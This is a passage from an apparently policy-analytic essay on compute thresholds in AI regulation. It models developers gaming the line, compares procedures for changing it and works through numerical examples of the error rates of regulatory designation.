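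Such guarantees are weak when there are few cases. With 20 candidate lines and 30 models, the formula gives about 14 excess mistakes, or nearly one for every two models, before counting any constant it leaves out. With 30,000 cases, the excess would be under 5% of cases. A legislature also cannot try out a new line for every model. It is therefore better to learn as much as possible from each case, through records and interviews about costs, than to wait for a long series of decisions.

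### When developers do not make their best response

All of this assumes that developers calculate correctly. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) analyzed people who misjudge how much weight a rule gives each feature, and supported the idea with user studies. They put too much effort into some features and too little into others, which can help or harm the rule-maker. Ahmadi and colleagues point to other work in which subjects respond with random errors, learn gradually or plan several rounds ahead.

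Companies with lawyers and engineers may respond more precisely than individuals do, as Nvidia and the carmakers did. But a startup may not know that it could have avoided a rule, and a large developer may choose not to trim a model because its researchers object or because it thinks doing so is improper.

In the running example, suppose only a share *p* of the developers who could profit from hiding do so. A line at 60 then wrongly exempts 10*p*% of models, and a line at 50 wrongly covers 10(1 − *p*)%. The line at 50 makes fewer errors only if more than half of these developers hide. If the regulator considers a wrongly exempt model three times as bad as a wrongly covered one, the line at 50 is better if more than a quarter hide. A regulator does not need to know *p* exactly, but it should look for evidence that gaming is reasonably common before tightening a line to compensate.

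### Procedures for changing the line

A regulator that knows where the line should be still needs the power to move it. Laws provide for this in several ways.

| Procedure | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number in a statute | 10^26 operations in three states | Developers can plan for years | The line ages until a legislature acts |
| Delegated power | The European Commission can amend the 10^25 line | Change without a new statute | The agency may delay or give in to lobbying |
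| Designation below the line | The Commission can designate individual models | Catches a dangerous model without burdening others | The regulator first has to find the model |
| Scheduled review | California's yearly recommendations | Somebody must look at the evidence regularly | The legislature can ignore the advice |

Fixed thresholds work well for features whose meaning changes slowly, such as revenue, but badly for compute. If better algorithms keep having the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, a compute threshold meant to track a given capability will be 2.5 times too high after one year and 16 times too high after three. The leaked federal draft would have taken away the states' ability to correct such an error.

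A delegated power allows faster changes but does not ensure them. As Kumar and Manning note, the EU can raise or lower its line, but in April 2026 the Commission had not committed to doing so. Deadlines would help, as would a rule that the line falls by a stated amount each year unless the agency explains why it should not. Developers could plan for a published schedule, and those who wanted a higher line would have to make their case in public. But the schedule would depend on a forecast of algorithmic progress, which could be too high or too low.

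Changing the line too often also causes problems. If it moved every month, developers could manipulate it, much as ride-sharing drivers manipulated fares in Zrnic and colleagues' example, and it could change during a training run that had taken months to plan. A yearly change that applies only to runs starting after a notice period seems a sensible compromise.

Scheduled reviews depend on the quality of their data. Reports from covered developers show whether the line catches too many harmless models, but nobody has to report on exempt ones. A regulator could fill this gap by testing a random sample of exempt models, but a small sample would prove little. If ten randomly chosen exempt models all turn out to be harmless, up to 26% of exempt models could still be dangerous, at the 95% confidence level. The regulator should therefore concentrate its tests on models close to the line and on those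 whose capabilities seem high for their compute.

By designating a model, the regulator can impose duties based on such tests without waiting for a new line. Designation also reduces the reward for gaming. Suppose the regulator has a 30% chance of finding and designating a dangerous model below the line before its developer has gained anything from the exemption. In the running example, the expected value of getting such a model under the line falls from $10 million to $7 million, so its developer will hide at most seven points. The regulator can then raise the line from 50 to 53 and still classify every model correctly, apart from the initial delay in any designation. Developers of harmless models would spend $24.5 million per hundred models on hiding, down from $50 million. If officials never used the power, developers would soon stop expecting it, and a line at 53 would wrongly exempt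 3% of all models.
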